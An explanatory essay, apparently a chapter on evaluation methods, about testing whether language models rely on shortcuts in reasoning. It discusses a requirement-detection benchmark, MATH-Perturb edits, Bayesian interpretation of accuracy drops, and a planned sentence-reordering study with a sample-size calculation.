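Li and colleagues tested whether the problem is more general by building a benchmark of 500 everyday questions. Most set a tempting cue, such as a nearby or cheap option, against an unstated requirement. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question ten times and got credit for a question only if all ten answers were right. No model scored above 75%.

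However, the researchers had removed the requirement from 141 of the 500 questions. One of these asks about picking up a gift card at the car wash, for which walking is fine. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.7% on the main questions with the requirement and 46.8% on the rewritten ones without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.5% and 60.3%. In many of the failures, therefore, models recommended driving when no car was needed, the opposite of the famous failure. A model that always answers "drive" would be correct on every car wash question that keeps the requirement.

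The rewritten questions also differed from the originals by ten words in length on average, so more than the requirement had changed. For the revision, the researchers wrote 100 closely matched pairs, in which the two versions differ in length by two words at most, and had people check them. They scored each model by its *selectivity*,

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

where $p_A$ is how often the model chooses the demanding option when the requirement holds, and $p_R$ is how often it does so when the requirement is absent. Always saying "drive" gives a selectivity of 0.

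Ten models took this test in July 2026. When an object had to be present, like the car at the car wash, they chose the demanding option 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 chose it 47% of the time on the questions about presence. When the requirement was absent, the models still chose the demanding option in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases.

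The matched pairs also cast doubt on a supposed remedy, which was to tell GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering. This instruction raised its score on the 500 questions from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the matched pairs, it hardly changed the model's answers when the requirement held, but made the model choose the demanding option 4.9 percentage points more often when the requirement was absent.

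### Small edits that make the old method fail

A meaning-preserving perturbation tests whether a model keeps its answer when it should. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model changes its method when it should. Twelve doctoral students edited 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection in two ways. The simple edit lets a solver use the original method. The hard edit changes the text about as little but makes that method fail. Both edits change the answer.

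The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the 18 models.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The drops on the hard edits don't show that the models used shortcuts, because the new problems require harder mathematics and a human expert would probably do worse on them too. The wrong answers are more useful evidence. In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the chance that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the edited problem, the three present in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. This puts the second presenter in the middle, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed in half of 20 attempts,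 and in about three of those ten failures it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers and estimated that such misapplied memories caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's. With a sample of 20, the true figure for o1-mini could be from about 20% to 64%. Counting only errors that exactly match the original problem's answer gives less than 10% for all but three of the models, but this misses errors that come from using the old method with new numbers.

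The simple edits exposed plain memorisation in one older model, MetaMath-13B. It solved 32.3% of the original problems that came from MATH's training set, but only 7.3% after the edits. On problems from the test set, which it was less likely to have seen, it scored 5.2% before the edits and 7.8% after.

In another test, the models saw the original problem and its solution before attempting the hard version. If they could tell when the old method no longer applied, this should mostly have helped. It did help them solve many problems they had failed before, but they also failed many that they had previously solved, and most gained less than 5 points overall.

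Newer scores on the hard edits come mainly from weaker models. Wizwand's *Mathematical Problem Solving on MATH-Perturb MP-hard* (2026) lists a best result of 56.3% in February 2026, among small open models that all scored below o1-mini. The strongest models have little room to improve on the original MATH problems. Gemini 3 Pro leads Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a retired leaderboard based on 500 of those problems, with 96.4%.

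Related tests suggest that strong models became much more robust during 2025. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that rewording competition problems lowered GPT-5's score by 0.8 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 0.2. *RIDE* (2025), which rewrote such problems to make them harder, found that 23 models lost 22% of their correct answers on average, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores stayed at 90% on one set of problems and 100% on the other.

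### How far a result should change our minds

We can work out how much a drop should affect our opinion of a model. All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose that we think it equally likely that a model relies on shortcuts and that it doesn't. We expect an accuracy drop with probability 0.9 if it uses shortcuts, and with probability 0.6 if it doesn't, because decoding and the other difficulties often cause drops too. After we observe a drop, the probability of shortcuts is

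$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.60$$

The drop has moved us only from 50% to 60%.

Now the model copies out the disguised Thomas-type problems perfectly and still gets most of them wrong. Suppose that this has a probability of 0.6 if the model uses shortcuts and 0.05 if it doesn't. Then

$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.6}{0.60 \times 0.6 + 0.40 \times 0.05} \approx 0.95$$

If the model had instead solved most of the problems it copied perfectly, the probability of shortcuts would have fallen to about 39%. The experiment is informative because either result would change that probability.

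The second calculation assumes that, once we know whether the model uses shortcuts, the drop doesn't make failure after a perfect copy any more or less likely. This is doubtful, since both results come from the same model on similar stories. If the stories are hard to follow, a model without shortcuts may both show the drop and fail after copying. Raising the 0.05 to 0.2 to allow for this lowers the estimate from 95% to 82%.

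The same assumption matters when people cite many drops at once. Ten independent drops, each 1.5 times as likely if the model uses shortcuts as if it doesn't, would raise the probability of shortcuts from 50% to 98%. But if all ten studies used text that is hard to decode, one decoding problem could explain every drop, and the tenth would add almost nothing to the evidence from the first.

A label can also hide the weak step in this argument. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* takes problems that a model always solves in their original form and labels its success "spurious" if accuracy falls by at least 25 points on any of seven kinds of rewrite. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on every rewrite and gets ten attempts at each kind. About 40% of the time, at least one of the seven scores will be 70% or lower by chance, which is low enough for the "spurious" label. Even a real drop of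 that size would not show what caused it.

### A complete reordering study

Suppose we want to know whether a particular model relies on sentence order in word problems. A program generates stories of six to ten sentences with new names and numbers, so the model can't have memorised the answers. Each story contains one event, like Thomas's loss, with a phrase that fixes when it happened, and another that doesn't affect the total, such as meeting a sister. The program calculates the right answer, the answer you get by using the sentences in the order given, and the answer you get by ignoring the moved sentence. It discards any story in which two of these are equal. Three people then solve each reordered version, and we drop the story if they disagree.

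The model sees each story in seven versions, every time in a new conversation:

1. the original story, which we send twice to measure random variation
2. the original with filler, as long in tokens as version 5
3. the story with the event moved to the end
4. version 3 printed twice in one prompt
5. version 3 with its words spelled backwards, which the model writes out before solving
6. the model's own copy from version 5, without the rest of the conversation
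7. version 5 after practice on 20 backwards sentences about other subjects

Comparing version 3 with version 1 shows whether order matters, and comparing version 2 with version 1 tests whether length causes overload. Comparing version 3 with version 4 tests the effect of one-way attention, and comparing it with version 5 tests the effect of decoding effort. Comparing version 5 with version 7 tests the effect of an unfamiliar format, and comparing it with version 6 shows whether the earlier text and working help or interfere.

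For the number of stories, let $\delta$ be the smallest drop worth detecting and $\psi$ the share of stories whose result changes in either direction. McNemar's test then needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha}\sqrt{\psi} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

stories. If the model loses 12% of the stories and gains 4%, then $\delta = 0.08$ and $\psi = 0.16$. Six comparisons offer six chances of a false alarm, so we use Holm's correction, as Jiang and Zhai did, which holds the smallest p-value to a threshold of 0.05/6. This makes $z_{\alpha}$ 2.64, and a 90% chance of detecting the drop makes $z_{\beta}$ 1.28. The formula then gives about 380, so we use 400 stories.

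The study should start with a pilot on other stories to find a length at which the model gets 80 to 90% of the originals right. If the model hardly ever fails, the study would need too many stories to be practical. For example, detecting a drop of 0.8 percentage points, about what GPT-5 lost in *MathRobust-LV*, would take roughly 7,700 stories if 2% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 1.2% from wrong to right.

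Before the main run, we publish the predictions and the rules for judging them. The most important prediction concerns the wrong answers. We will count the shortcut explanation as supported if order lowers accuracy and at least half of the errors in version 3 match the answer that sentence order gives, both overall and among the stories that the model copied perfectly in version 5. We will count it as refuted if the share is below a fifth, and otherwise as undecided. In version 1, the model should almost never give the answer that sentence order gives for version 3. The perfectly copied stories may be easier than the rest, so we compare each with the same story in plain spelling, not with the average of all stories.

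A program should score the final numbers, because a language model acting as judge can make errors. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to questions from which they had removed the requirement being tested. When told what that requirement was, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong.

Finally, we ask three yes/no questions about each version 3 story, such as whether Thomas had already lost the bills when he met his sister. The total doesn't depend on the answers, but they help show whether a model that answers 290 has a timeline with the loss in the wrong place or no timeline at all. If it has the wrong timeline, all three answers should fit a loss at the end. Guessing would produce those three answers one time in eight. With these questions, the study needs about 4,400 responses per model.

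Some questions would remain even if the experiments went to plan. A model could pass by sorting events according to phrases such as "on the way home", which are still cues, though fairly good ones. More varied stories would make this less likely, but no finite set could rule out every such rule. Telling the model to write out the text may also make it work more carefully than usual, so success in version 5 would show that it can do the task, but not that it does so without being asked for a copy.

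The study also couldn't fully separate the effect of one-way attention from that of a habit learned in training. If repeating the text helps, the second copy may have supplied information that the early tokens lacked, or it may have given a model that reads in order another pass through the story. To tell these apart, researchers would have to train two models on the same text, one with one-way attention and one with two-way attention, and give both the same 400 stories.
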